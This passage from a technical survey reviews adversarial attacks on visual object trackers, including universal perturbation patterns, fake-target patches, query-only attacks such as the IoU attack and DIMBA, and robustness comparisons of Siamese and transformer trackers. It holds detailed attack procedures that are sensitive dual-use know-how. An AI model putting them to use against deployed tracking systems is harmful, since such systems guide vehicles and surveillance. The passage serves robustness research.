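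Their loss combines the cooling and shrinking terms with a "shift loss" that promotes one anchor four grid cells below the centre. For the 60-pixel object in the earlier examples, that is about 30 pixels in the original frame. The pattern is fixed within the search region, which follows the box, so after the box moves down 30 pixels, the same pattern pushes it down again. If every push succeeded, a stationary object would be out of view after about five frames.

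The table shows the results for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100, with changes of at most 8 levels per pixel value.

| Attack | Success | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 91.0 |
| Cooling-shrinking, template and search regions | 33.1 | 48.4 |
| One pattern per video, without the shift loss | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| One pattern per video, with the shift loss | 14.9 | 18.3 |

The single pattern does far more damage than a generator that runs on every frame when it is trained with the shift loss, but slightly less without it. The advantage therefore comes from giving the tracker a false position to follow. When the perturbation is limited to 16 levels, success falls to 7.0.

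The cosine window limits how far away the false position should be. The success score was between 13.8 and 16.6 for shifts of two to eight grid cells, but 22.6 for a shift of ten. With OpenMMLab's window setting, an anchor four cells from the centre is selected only if its raw score is about 0.18 higher than the centre's, and at ten cells the difference must be about 0.67.

The classification terms matter more here than the box terms. Used alone, the classification terms reduce success to 19.1, while the box terms reduce it to 46.4. Jia and colleagues found the opposite for RTAA. A likely reason is that RTAA's classification loss raises scores across the whole background, while the shift loss concentrates on one place.

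On VOT2018, the pattern increased the number of restarts from 69 to 1,524, or about one every 14 frames. The tracker pauses for five of those frames before restarting, so it ran for about nine frames before each failure. These figures come from the paper's table; its text misattributes SiamRPN's results on this dataset to SiamRPN++. The pattern kept working after restarts, even though each one gave the tracker a template that the generator had never received.

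Long-term trackers are also harder to attack with a generator that runs on every frame. The long-term version of SiamRPN++ enlarges its search region to 850 by 850 pixels when its confidence falls below 0.8. The generator must then process about 11 times as many pixels, and the tracker gets a wider view to find the object again in. A successful attack should therefore make the tracker confident in a false box. On a long-term dataset, the single pattern lowered the tracker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.18. Cooling-shrinking on search regions lowered it to 0.48 and reduced the tracker's speed from 16.3 to 6.4 frames per second.

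To control which way the box moves, Nakka and Salzmann gave the generator an extra input channel, a mask marking where the false box should appear. Before tracking begins, the attacker computes patterns for 12 directions, which takes about a tenth of a second. In each frame, the attacker works out which way the box should move and adds the pattern for the closest of these directions.

They tested paths that moved 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically per frame, and paths that followed the object at an offset of 80 pixels along each axis. With a limit of 16 levels, the box's centre was within 20 pixels of the chosen point in the following shares of frames:

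| Dataset | Constant direction | Fixed offset from the object |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| VOT2018 | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| UAV123 | 45.2% | 39.9% |

The offset test is much harder to pass by accident than FAN's, because the chosen point is 113 pixels from the object's centre. But the patterns control the box only coarsely. They set the direction of each move and were all trained for jumps of four grid cells, whereas the constant path advances by only about 4 pixels per frame, so the box may have to overshoot and come back.

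### Do different templates defeat a universal pattern?

Guo and colleagues wrote in the introduction to SPARK that universal perturbations are "often ineffective" because tracked objects differ. The argument is plausible because the template changes from video to video, but they did not test it.

Later work by Nakka and Salzmann contradicts it. They noticed that their trained generator produced nearly the same pattern whatever template it received. They then computed one pattern from the first OTB100 video and used it on all the others. The table gives success scores on OTB100 with perturbations limited to 8 levels.

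| Tracker | No attack | New pattern for each video | One pattern for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 0.657 | 0.217 | 0.212 |
| SiamBAN | 0.692 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| SiamCAR | 0.696 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| Ocean (online version) | 0.669 | 0.345 | 0.338 |
| DiMP | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.638 |

Computing a new pattern for each video had no clear benefit over reusing one pattern across videos. Results on UAV123 and LaSOT were similar. The pattern also worked on trackers other than the SiamRPN++ model Nakka and Salzmann had used for training. The exception on the short videos was DiMP, which keeps relearning what the object looks like.

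Nakka and Salzmann found that the universal pattern looks like a small object at the shifted position. This helps explain why the template matters so little, since a false object can look the same every time, whereas a pattern that hides an object has to cancel features that differ between a car and a dog. The results without the shift loss fit this explanation on OTB100, where a pattern made for each video reduced SiamCAR's success to 0.444 and the universal one only to 0.567, but not on UAV123 and LaSOT, where the universal pattern did about as well or better.

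Adapting the perturbation to the video may still help. The generator's patterns hardly varied, so the comparison does not show what a pattern truly fitted to one video could do. RTAA, which computes a new perturbation for every frame, lowered SiamRPN++'s success on OTB100 further than Nakka and Salzmann's single pattern did, even when that pattern could change pixel values by up to 16 levels.

Jia and colleagues also developed a universal version of RTAA. It goes through pairs of training images and adds the gradient of the RTAA loss to a shared pattern, skipping pairs on which the pattern already makes the tracker fail. (The printed algorithm reverses this condition.) Applying the finished pattern takes only one addition per frame, so the tracker runs at close to its normal speed.

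### A fake target that works on any video

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) dealt with differing templates by changing the template too, in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*. The attacker adds one fixed pattern to the whole template and a small fixed patch to the search region, where the attacker wants the tracker to look. The patch is translucent because the attacker adds its values to the image instead of covering it. The pattern on the template weakens the match with the real object and makes the template match the patch.

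The victim is SiamFC++ with the feature network GoogLeNet. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick random videos, and two random frames from each. One frame supplies the template and the other the search region.
2. Add the current pattern to the template, and the current patch to the search region within 64 pixels of the real object's centre.
3. Label the positions inside the patch as "target" and all others as "background", including those on the real object. Use the patch's position and size as the correct box.
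4. Change the pattern and patch by 0.1 per value in the direction that reduces the tracker's training loss on these labels, plus a penalty on their size.

Li, Shi and colleagues kept the tracker's parameters frozen and ran 8,192 such steps on batches of 96 images from four large datasets. A change that helps with only one object gains little on the next batch, so the changes that build up are those that work on many objects and backgrounds. Training also works with the tracker's own predictions in place of hand-drawn boxes. With predictions, average overlap with the fake target on the GOT-10k validation videos was 0.833, compared with 0.840 with hand-drawn boxes.

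The next table shows that the attack needs both parts. It gives the average overlap of the predicted box with the real object and with the fake target on those videos.

| What the attacker alters | Overlap with real object | Overlap with fake target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.760 | not given |
| Template | 0.510 | 0.156 |
| Search region | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| Both | 0.153 | 0.840 |

The tracker followed the fake target more accurately than it had followed the real object. The same happened on OTB2015 (0.759 against 0.642) and LaSOT (0.691 against 0.525). These results are stronger evidence of control than a 20-pixel test. They also have a usable baseline, since overlap with the fake target was only 0.14 after one training step, when the patterns were still almost blank.

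In these tests, the fake target stayed 2 pixels from the edge of the real object's box. Li, Shi and colleagues took the object's positions from the datasets, but an attacker on live video would need to know where the object is in every frame to keep the fake target there. The attack does not depend on staying close, however, as the overlap was 0.845 when the fake target moved steadily in a fixed direction.

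The main drawback is visibility. The size penalty sets no firm limit, and the finished patterns reduced SSIM to 0.79 for the template and 0.56 inside the patch. A 32-by-32 patch, which covers about 1% of the search region, still lowered overlap with the real object to 0.146. Another version changed brightness faintly across the whole search region and confined colour changes to the patch, which raised the patch's SSIM to 0.78 but lowered overlap with the fake target to 0.682.

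An attacker who does not need to steer the tracker can leave out the patch. As a baseline, Li, Shi and colleagues trained one universal pattern for the whole search region. It reduced overlap with the real object to 0.09, compared with 0.153 for their main attack. The training and test videos were separate, so this is further evidence against Guo and colleagues' claim.

The paper on the fake-target attack makes two errors when comparing it with *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*. It lists the latter attack's 8 milliseconds as time per frame, although the attack needs that time only once per video. It also gives that attack's targeted precision on OTB2015 as 69.2%, which is the VOT2018 result. The correct figure is 53.7%, so the fake-target attack, at 79.5%, leads by more than the paper reports, though the two attacks were tested on different trackers and paths.

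### The shuffle attack

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking*, built a universal pattern from very few frames. They measured how strongly the loss responds to changes in each video's opening frame and kept the videos with the largest gradients. They then put these videos in random order, took one random frame from each and made one gradient step per frame, with a limit of 16 levels. Because each step starts from the pattern left by the earlier ones, the order affects the result, so they repeated the process with 50 orders and kept the pattern with the highest total loss. The paper describes adding this pattern only to search regions, while a poster by Liu and colleagues describes adding it to the template as well.

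The loss has three parts. One turns the search region's features away from their clean values, another lowers the scores of all candidates, and the third shrinks the predicted box and pushes it in a set direction. Against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100, each part alone reduced precision to between 54.1% and 59.4%. Combining the feature part with one of the other two reduced it to 50.0% or 51.2%, and using all three reduced it to 32.7%.

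Liu and colleagues explain the score part of the loss as a way around the cosine window. But when an attack only lowers scores, the window can hold the box in place, whereas it does not limit a false box offset. The full loss may therefore give strong results because it combines low scores with a false offset, but the paper does not report results for those two alone.

The attack lowered the same tracker's success from 69.6 to 23.6 on OTB100 and its expected average overlap from 0.413 to 0.072 on VOT2018. The one-shot template attack lowered them to 26.2 and 0.115. The gap is wider on VOT2018, where a restart gives the tracker a clean template and so removes the one-shot perturbation.

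These results may overstate the attack's effectiveness, since Liu and colleagues apparently fitted the pattern on videos from the benchmark they used for testing. This is less of a concern for their smallest training set, which contained only ten frames, one from each of ten videos. The resulting pattern still lowered precision by 35%, although most of the test videos were not used to make it.

### Low-frequency noise

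Hou, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking*, use the word "universal" differently. Their attack repeatedly alters the image and queries the tracker to find a more harmful perturbation, without using a fixed pattern or a trained generator.

The search uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Restricting the search to low frequencies, which represent broad, smooth variations rather than fine detail, leaves far fewer values to choose. Keeping only the lowest 32 frequencies in each direction, for example, would leave 3,072 numbers instead of nearly 200,000 colour values. An attacker without gradients has to try directions almost blindly, so a smaller space saves queries if it still contains harmful patterns.

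*A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method* (2026), a study of adversarial examples in general, found that perturbations concentrate in the upper part of the low-frequency bands. A search limited to the very lowest frequencies could therefore miss useful patterns. Smooth patterns also suit an attacker who alters the whole frame, because they lose less than fine detail does when the tracker resizes its crop.

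On OTB100, the attack reduced SiamRPN++'s success score from 0.695 to 0.163. Two transformer trackers also fell, TrTr from 0.683 to 0.160 and GRM from 0.701 to 0.165. SSIM was between 0.85 and 0.87 for these three trackers, so by this measure the attack altered the images more than FAN did.

The search is too slow for live video at 30 frames per second. Against SiamRPN++, the stronger version took 128 milliseconds per frame and reduced expected average overlap to 0.020. A version that prepares its search directions in advance took 56 milliseconds and reduced it to 0.077. The attack is also less effective on weak hardware. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the stronger version made about a third as many queries as on a laptop's graphics card, and the tracker's success score was 0.42, compared with 0.21 on the laptop.

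## Attacks that only query the tracker's output

The low-frequency attack is a query attack, so the attacker needs to see only the tracker's output, not its parameters or gradients. For some query attacks, the predicted boxes are enough.

### What a box reveals

Query attacks on image classifiers differ in what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability of each label, and in a decision-based attack, only the predicted label. That label gives the attacker little guidance because it stays the same until the attack succeeds. The first decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, avoids this problem by starting from a large perturbation that already fools the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that the attack then reduces the perturbation while keeping the classifier fooled.

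A tracker's box is more informative than a classifier's label because its position and size can change gradually. The attacker runs the tracker on a clean frame and an altered copy, then computes the IoU of the two boxes. A fall in IoU from 1 to 0.9 shows that the perturbation has some effect, long before the tracker loses the object.

The IoU gives the attacker limited information. If the tracker rounds its output to whole pixels, the smallest sideways move of a 60-pixel-wide box lowers the IoU to 0.97, and a perturbation too weak to cause that move leaves the IoU unchanged. Once the two boxes no longer overlap, the IoU is 0 however far apart they are, so the attacker cannot use it to push them further apart. Each query also yields only one IoU value, whereas one backward pass through SiamRPN++ gives a white-box attacker a derivative for every colour value in the search region.

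### Why a tracker is awkward to query

Unlike an image classifier's output, a tracker's output depends on the frames it has already processed. SiamRPN++ carries over the centre and size of its last box. If one trial moves the box by 10 pixels, the next trial starts from a search region 10 pixels out of place, and the attacker cannot compare the two results fairly. The problem is worse for trackers such as DiMP, which relearn the object's appearance during the video, because they can learn from the trial frames.

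The attacker therefore has to return the tracker to the same state before every trial. In a laboratory, the researcher can easily save and restore that state. An outside attacker could do the same with a private copy of the tracker, given the same first box and frames as the victim's. But someone who has the tracker's parameters can usually also compute gradients, which allow stronger attacks. A query attack makes most sense when the attacker can run the copy but can't access its parameters, as with a compiled program that returns only boxes.

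If attackers cannot save the tracker's state, they can instead restart the tracker and replay the video up to the current frame for every trial. For a 590-frame video with 21 trials per frame, the tracker would process about 3.7 million frames instead of about 12,500. At 75 frames per second, that takes more than 13 hours instead of less than three minutes. Replaying works only if the tracker gives the same output each time it processes the same frames.

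A live tracker allows neither method. It processes each frame once, so the attacker gets one trial per frame, and the scene has changed by the next trial.

### The IoU attack

Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, used the overlap between boxes to guide a random search. They are the same four researchers who designed RTAA, but this attack needs only the tracker's predicted boxes. For each frame after the first, it works as follows:

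1. Run the tracker on the clean frame and record its box.
2. Add heavy random noise to a copy of the frame, enough to make the tracker's box badly wrong. Call this noisy image $H$.
3. Go back to the clean frame and add part of the perturbation found for the previous frame.
4. Draw random noise patterns and keep those that leave the image equally far from the clean frame. Run the tracker on each result and choose the one with the lowest overlap score.
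5. Move the chosen image a small step towards $H$, adjusting the step so that the score falls.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the score drops below a threshold or the perturbation reaches its maximum size.

All images at the same distance from the clean frame form a contour of equal noise. Step 4 moves along a contour to find a more harmful pattern without adding noise, and step 5 crosses to a slightly noisier contour. If $I_k$ is the current image and $\eta$ the chosen pattern, the two steps together give

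$$I_{k+1}=(I_k+\eta)+\epsilon\,\psi(H,\,I_k+\eta)$$

where $\psi$ is the direction towards $H$ and $\epsilon$ sets the length of the step. The search therefore runs from light noise to heavy noise, the reverse of the Boundary Attack, and the attacker can stop as soon as the overlap is low enough.

The score combines two overlaps:

$$S=\lambda\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_t^{\text{orig}},B_t^{j})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_{t-1}^{\text{orig}},B_t^{j})$$

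Here $B_t^{j}$ is the box for candidate image $j$, $B_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the box for the clean current frame, $B_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}$ is the box for the clean previous frame, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

This made-up example shows one choice in step 4. The clean box measures 60 by 60 pixels and has moved 6 pixels to the right since the previous frame. The attacker sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 and tests three candidates.

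| Box for the altered frame | IoU with current clean box | IoU with previous clean box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels to the right of the clean box | 0.714 | 0.579 | 0.647 |
| 10 pixels to the left of the clean box | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| Same centre, shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.683 |

The attacker chooses the first candidate. Without the second term, it would have chosen the shrunken box, which has the lowest overlap with the current clean box. The second term favours boxes that have moved away from the previous position, and here it pushes the box ahead of the moving object. Suppose the step towards $H$ then moves the box another 4 pixels to the right. The overlaps fall to 0.622 and 0.500, and the score falls to 0.561, so the attacker accepts the step and begins the next round.

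The clean boxes should come from a second copy of the tracker that runs only on clean frames. If the attacker takes them from the attacked copy after it has drifted, those boxes may lie on the background, and pushing the predicted box away from them could return it to the object.

The printed algorithm also leaves the size of the perturbation unclear. It replaces the clean frame with a version that already contains noise from the previous frame, then measures new noise relative to that version. If the algorithm is taken literally, the carried-over noise does not count towards the maximum.

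### Results and queries per frame

Jia and colleagues tested SiamRPN++, DiMP and LTMU. LTMU is a long-term tracker that searches for the object again after losing it and has a module that decides when to update. Each cell with three numbers gives the results without an attack, with random noise of the same strength, and with the IoU attack.

| Tracker | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO | VOT2018 failures | Queries per frame |
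|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 / 0.631 / 0.499 | 0.413 / 0.301 / 0.129 | 51 / 78 / 250 | 21.2 |
| DiMP | 0.671 / 0.659 / 0.592 | 0.427 / 0.363 / 0.248 | 31 / 43 / 85 | 31.4 |
| LTMU | 0.672 / 0.622 / 0.517 | 0.195 / 0.178 / 0.120 | 150 / 172 / 282 | 54.2 |

Random noise alone accounts for 15% to 39% of each drop in success or EAO, so most of the damage comes from the attack's search. DiMP lost the least on OTB100. LTMU's EAO is low even without an attack because its search for a lost object causes extra restarts in the VOT software.

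The attack also worked on VOT2018-LT, a set of 35 long videos that average 4,200 frames. The F-score fell by 27.5% for SiamRPN++, 27.3% for DiMP and 14.8% for LTMU.

On OTB100, the IoU attack lowered SiamRPN++'s success score by 19.6 points, about half the 37.2-point drop from the white-box cooling-shrinking attack, though the paper describes the IoU attack as slightly weaker. RTAA lowered the score by about 66 points in the team's later tests.

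The two features designed for video strengthen the attack only slightly on SiamRPN++. The full attack reduced the tracker's EAO on VOT2018 to 0.129, compared with 0.149 without the overlap with the previous box and 0.134 without the reused perturbation. The features mattered more for LTMU, where removing either one left the EAO at about 0.15 instead of 0.120. At least on SiamRPN++, most of the attack's effect therefore comes from the random search guided by the current clean box.

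The paper measures the noise by its Euclidean length and gives neither a maximum change per pixel nor a structural similarity (SSIM) score, so it is hard to judge how visible the noise is.

### Whether the IoU attack could run live

At 30 frames per second, 21.2 queries per frame require 636 tracker runs per second, but SiamRPN++ runs only about 75 times per second. The attack would require 942 runs per second on DiMP and 1,626 on LTMU.

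Measured times lead to the same conclusion. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* reports that the IoU attack took 150 milliseconds per frame on SiamRPN++ and 212 on DiMP, or about 7 and 5 frames per second, and more than 600 milliseconds on two transformer trackers. An attacker could test the candidates within one round in parallel on several copies of the tracker, but each round has to wait for the previous one.

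The attack is practical for recorded video. At 150 milliseconds per frame, attacking a 590-frame video takes about a minute and a half, provided the attacker can rewind the tracker.

### DIMBA

In DIMBA, the first-frame attack by Yin and colleagues, the attacker restarts the tracker for every trial and so doesn't need to save its state. But the attacker must run the tracker through the whole video to learn the effect of each change.

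The first of the search's three stages produces 30 heavily altered versions of the first frame. Half of them take texture from other videos, limited to visually prominent areas. For the other half, the attacker repeatedly tries 15 random directions and moves the image in the most harmful one, with some momentum from earlier moves.

The second stage removes noise that contributes little. It divides the frame into a 16 by 16 grid, and a network trained by reinforcement learning deletes the noise from one square at a time. It stops when a deletion would let the tracker recover too much.

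The third stage weakens the remaining noise. For a noise pattern $\phi$, let $g(\phi)$ be the smallest strength at which the tracker still fails badly enough. The attacker finds this value by binary search, then looks for a pattern that needs less strength:

$$\hat{\nabla} g(\phi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\phi+\rho u_k)-g(\phi)\big)\,u_k$$

Each $u_k$ is a random direction and $\rho$ is a small step. The sign shows only whether the changed pattern needs more or less strength, which takes fewer queries to find than the exact difference. The estimate uses 100 directions per round, for up to 60 rounds.

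DIMBA needs the tracker's predicted boxes for the entire video and measures damage by comparing them with the true, hand-drawn boxes. An attacker without hand-drawn boxes could use the tracker's predictions on the clean video instead. DIMBA's printed formula for robustness counts the frames in which the tracker still overlaps the object, but its algorithm uses the result as a count of failures.

The table lists success scores on OTB100. PrDiMP is a successor to DiMP, and ADNet moves its bounding box by a series of learned actions.

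| Tracker | No attack | Random noise | IoU attack | DIMBA | One-shot attack (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6 | 65.2 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 25.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 66.1 | 59.4 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 |
| ADNet | 63.7 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| PrDiMP | 69.5 | 66.0 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 28.1 |

DIMBA does about as much damage as the IoU attack but alters only the first frame instead of nearly every frame. It lowered the success score of TrTr, a transformer tracker, from 71.5 to 54.2. The one-shot attack, which also alters only the first frame but uses gradients, is much stronger on every tracker. DIMBA had less effect on other datasets, lowering SiamRPN++'s success score by 10.8% on UAV123 and 9.0% on LaSOT.

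The 2022 preprint allows strong noise, with changes of up to 64 levels. In a separate test on PrDiMP, the success score was 58.7 with a limit of 16 levels, 50.4 with 40 and 51.1 with 64, so most of the effect came from the first 40 levels. All the scores in that test were above the 44.5 in the main comparison. The SSIM test also lists a success score of 44.5, at an SSIM of 0.84, but its precision score is 80.9, compared with 70.0 in the main comparison.

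### Counting DIMBA's queries

Yin and colleagues report the following average numbers of queries against SiamRPN++:

| Dataset | IoU attack | DIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 81,460 | 43,295 |
| UAV123 | 129,802 | 108,901 |
| LaSOT | 228,570 | 186,285 |
| VOT2018 | 96,890 | 98,792 |

DIMBA loses its advantage on VOT2018, where it has to attack a new first frame after every restart.

The totals are hard to interpret because the paper does not define "query". If a query is a full run through a 590-frame video, 43,295 queries would take SiamRPN++ about 95 hours. If a query is a single frame, they amount to only 73 full runs, fewer than the 100 directions tested in one round of the third stage.

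The paper also argues that DIMBA's query count does not depend on video length. But the count is 4.3 times as high on LaSOT as on OTB100, and LaSOT's videos are a little over four times as long. This suggests that the count includes the frames processed in each run.

The baseline of 81,460 queries per video is also doubtful, because the IoU attack's original figure of 21.2 queries per frame implies about 12,500 for an average OTB100 video. By that estimate, DIMBA uses more than three times as many queries as the IoU attack, and each may involve far more computation.

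### Query attacks of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 low-frequency attack is much stronger than the IoU attack, even on DiMP. According to *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking*, it lowered DiMP's success score on OTB100 from 0.671 to 0.257, while the IoU attack lowered it to 0.592. On VOT2018 it caused 941 failures, compared with 85 for the IoU attack. The altered OTB100 images had an SSIM of about 0.88. Without an SSIM for the IoU attack, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a better search and how much from stronger noise.

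It also makes more queries. On a laptop's graphics card, the version that generates search directions during the attack made about 105, and the version that prepares them in advance made about 198. The first version takes 128 milliseconds per frame on SiamRPN++. If the 105 queries are also per frame and come from a similar setup, each takes just over a millisecond, much less than a normal run of SiamRPN++. So the attack probably tests many candidates in parallel, which would require several copies of the tracker in the same state.

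Tracker studies from 2026 contain little about query attacks. Liang and colleagues cite the IoU attack as a decision-based method but leave it out of their experiments on AVTrack. Gebremedhin and colleagues tested their attack in a black-box setting by applying finished perturbations to other models, without querying those models.

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), from a neighbouring field, describes DACES, an evolutionary search against models that return only labels. Its selective querying allows 80% more generations of candidates on the same query budget. If the IoU attack could reduce its queries by the same proportion, it would need about 12 per frame on SiamRPN++ instead of 21, but live video would still require about 350 tracker runs per second.

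*DTP-Attack* (2026) applies a decision-based search to models that predict where vehicles will move. Like DIMBA's third stage, it searches along the boundary between successful and failed attacks. It did more damage than score-based attacks across 100 scenarios, although those attacks use more of the model's output. However, only the score-based attacks had to keep the vehicles' movements within fixed physical limits. DTP-Attack's advantage may come from not having those limits, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker can do without scores.

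## Transformer trackers compared with Siamese trackers

A query attack works on any tracker that returns a box, so the same attack can test both Siamese and transformer trackers. Gradient attacks usually do more damage, but many of them compute their loss from outputs that some transformer trackers don't provide. A transformer tracker can therefore look robust only because nobody has run a strong attack on it.

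### How the main transformer designs work

TransT, from 2021, stays closest to the Siamese layout. Two convolutional streams extract features from the template and the search region separately, and attention then takes the place of correlation. In a self-attention block, the features $X$ of one crop exchange information among themselves:

$$X' = X + \mathrm{MultiHead}(X+P,\; X+P,\; X)$$

The three inputs supply the queries, keys and values. $P$ encodes each feature's position in the crop, and MultiHead runs the attention several times in parallel with different learned weights. In a cross-attention block, the features $X_q$ of one crop take in information from the features $X_{kv}$ of the other:

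$$X'_q = X_q + \mathrm{MultiHead}(X_q+P_q,\; X_{kv}+P_{kv},\; X_{kv})$$

A small network of two linear layers follows each cross-attention block. A final cross-attention block merges the two streams. The tracker then predicts a score and a box at each of 1,024 positions and keeps the box with the highest score. Two later versions, TransT-SEG and TransT-M, can also outline the object with a mask.

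MixFormer, from 2022, extracts features and compares the crops in the same layers. With $t$ for the template and $s$ for the search region, its attention is

$$A_t=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t k_t^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)v_t, \qquad A_s=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_s [k_t;k_s]^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)[v_t;v_s]$$

where the square brackets join the tokens of both crops into one list. Search tokens attend to both crops, but template tokens attend only to each other. This saves computation and keeps distractors in the search region out of the template's features. It also means that a perturbed search region cannot corrupt the template's features within the same frame. MixFormer returns one box and one confidence score, which also helps it decide when to refresh an extra template. MixFormerM adds a separate network, AlphaRefine, that draws the mask.

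OSTrack, also from 2022, likewise processes both crops together, but information flows in both directions, so a perturbation in the search region can affect the template's features. To save time, OSTrack gradually discards search patches that look like background. If an attack made it discard the object's patches, the remaining layers would have little information about where the object is.

ROMTrack, from 2023, processes two copies of the template. One attends only to itself, so the search region does not influence it, while the other exchanges information with the search region. ROMTrack also carries some tokens over from the previous frame. Its output stage locates the object's centre and returns a single box.

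### Which attacks fit which trackers

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tried to run four older attacks on seven trackers, using the developers' released code for each attack and tracker. Besides Siamese and transformer trackers, the seven included DiMP and PrDiMP, which learn to separate the object from its background during the video.

| Attack | What it uses | SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN | TransT | MixFormerM, ROMTrack | DiMP, PrDiMP |
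|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | gradients through candidates' scores and boxes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RTAA | gradients through candidates' scores and boxes | yes | yes | no | no |
| IoU attack | predicted boxes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cooling-shrinking | a template crop and a search crop | yes | yes | yes | no |

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used the published cooling-shrinking generators, which were trained to fool SiamRPN++, so they were running a transfer attack on every tracker in the table. As a result, no attack on MixFormerM or ROMTrack used that tracker's own gradients.

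A "no" in the table means only that the original loss does not fit the tracker's usual output. A centre-based output stage such as ROMTrack's normally scores every position before it outputs a box, and a white-box attacker who can edit the code could still build a loss from those scores. RTAA did severe damage when Liang and colleagues ran it on AVTrack, which also sends template and search tokens through one stack of transformer layers. At least some trackers of this type are therefore vulnerable to older gradient attacks once someone adapts them.

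### The VOT2022 results

The first comparison used VOT2022, which scores boxes and masks separately. The table lists expected average overlap (EAO).

| Attack | TransT-SEG, boxes | TransT-SEG, masks | MixFormerM, boxes | MixFormerM, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.589 |
| Cooling-shrinking | 0.285 | 0.458 | 0.308 | 0.562 |
| IoU attack | 0.231 | 0.334 | 0.246 | 0.359 |
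| RTAA | 0.058 | 0.067 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SPARK | 0.012 | 0.011 | not applicable | not applicable |

The two gradient attacks made TransT-SEG's tracking fail almost completely, while cooling-shrinking hardly affected TransT-SEG or MixFormerM. MixFormerM's box score rose slightly under cooling-shrinking, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Of the four attacks, only the IoU attack substantially damaged both trackers, and neither tracker was clearly more robust to it. MixFormerM lost less of its box score than TransT-SEG (19% against 23%) but more of its mask score (39% against 33%). Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the mask results that MixFormerM is more robust. It finished with the higher EAO, but it had also started higher, and its mask quality before failure dropped below TransT-SEG's (0.660 against 0.710).

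The mask results also test different components, because TransT-SEG predicts boxes and masks with a single network, whereas MixFormerM gets its masks from AlphaRefine. AlphaRefine may therefore be the cause of a bad mask from MixFormerM, in which case the mask is little evidence about MixFormer's attention layers.

TransT-SEG's box accuracy also changed oddly under the IoU attack, rising from 0.472 to 0.495 while its robustness fell from 0.772 to 0.569. VOT2022 measures accuracy only on the frames before a failure. If the attack makes the tracker fail when a video gets difficult, the difficult frames are left out and the average can rise. Box accuracy is also strangely low without an attack. MixFormerM averaged an IoU of 0.479 for boxes and 0.798 for masks in this test, while plain MixFormer averaged 0.696 for boxes on GOT-10k, even though failed frames lower the average there. The predicted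 boxes and the VOT2022 annotations may follow different conventions, which would make small changes in the box scores hard to interpret.

### Siamese and transformer trackers under the same attacks

On GOT-10k, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran every applicable combination. These are the average overlap scores:

| Tracker | No attack | Cooling-shrinking | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
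| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.597 | – | – |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.679 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 0.048 |
| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.625 | – | – |
| PrDiMP | 0.645 | – | 0.585 | – | – |
| DiMP | 0.602 | – | 0.549 | – | – |
| SiamRPN | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.279 | 0.032 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.389 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.255 | 0.037 |

TransT is the only transformer tracker here that was tested against gradient attacks, and it did no better than the Siamese trackers SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN. RTAA reduced the scores of all three by more than 90%. SPARK reduced TransT's score by 81%, but SiamRPN's by only 31% and DaSiamRPN's by 34%. TransT scored far higher than the Siamese trackers without an attack, but under SPARK it scored about half as much as they did.

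Under the IoU attack, the transformer trackers TransT, ROMTrack and MixFormer lost 26%, 18% and about 10% of their scores, while the Siamese trackers DaSiamRPN and SiamRPN lost 18% and about 10%. The transformer trackers still had the highest absolute scores, except for TransT, which fell below DiMP and PrDiMP. Whether transformers count as more robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the remaining score or by the share lost. The study's abstract stresses robustness, while its conclusion stresses that transformer trackers' scores dropped more than other trackers' scores.

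The comparison also uses weak Siamese trackers. Both scored about 0.4 without an attack, well below the 0.518 that Xu and colleagues list for SiamRPN++ on the same benchmark. DaSiamRPN also ran with parameters released for OTB100. A tracker that already fails on many videos has fewer successes for an attack to spoil. A fairer test would use SiamRPN++ or a later Siamese tracker whose clean score is closer to TransT's.

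The paper links robustness to how thoroughly a tracker mixes template and search features, and it ranks ROMTrack first for mixing, followed by MixFormer and then TransT. Its GOT-10k results don't consistently support this order. Under cooling-shrinking, ROMTrack lost the least performance (2%) and MixFormer the most of the three (8%), but under the IoU attack MixFormer lost the least. The three trackers also differ in many other ways, so the effect of mixing can't be isolated from these results.

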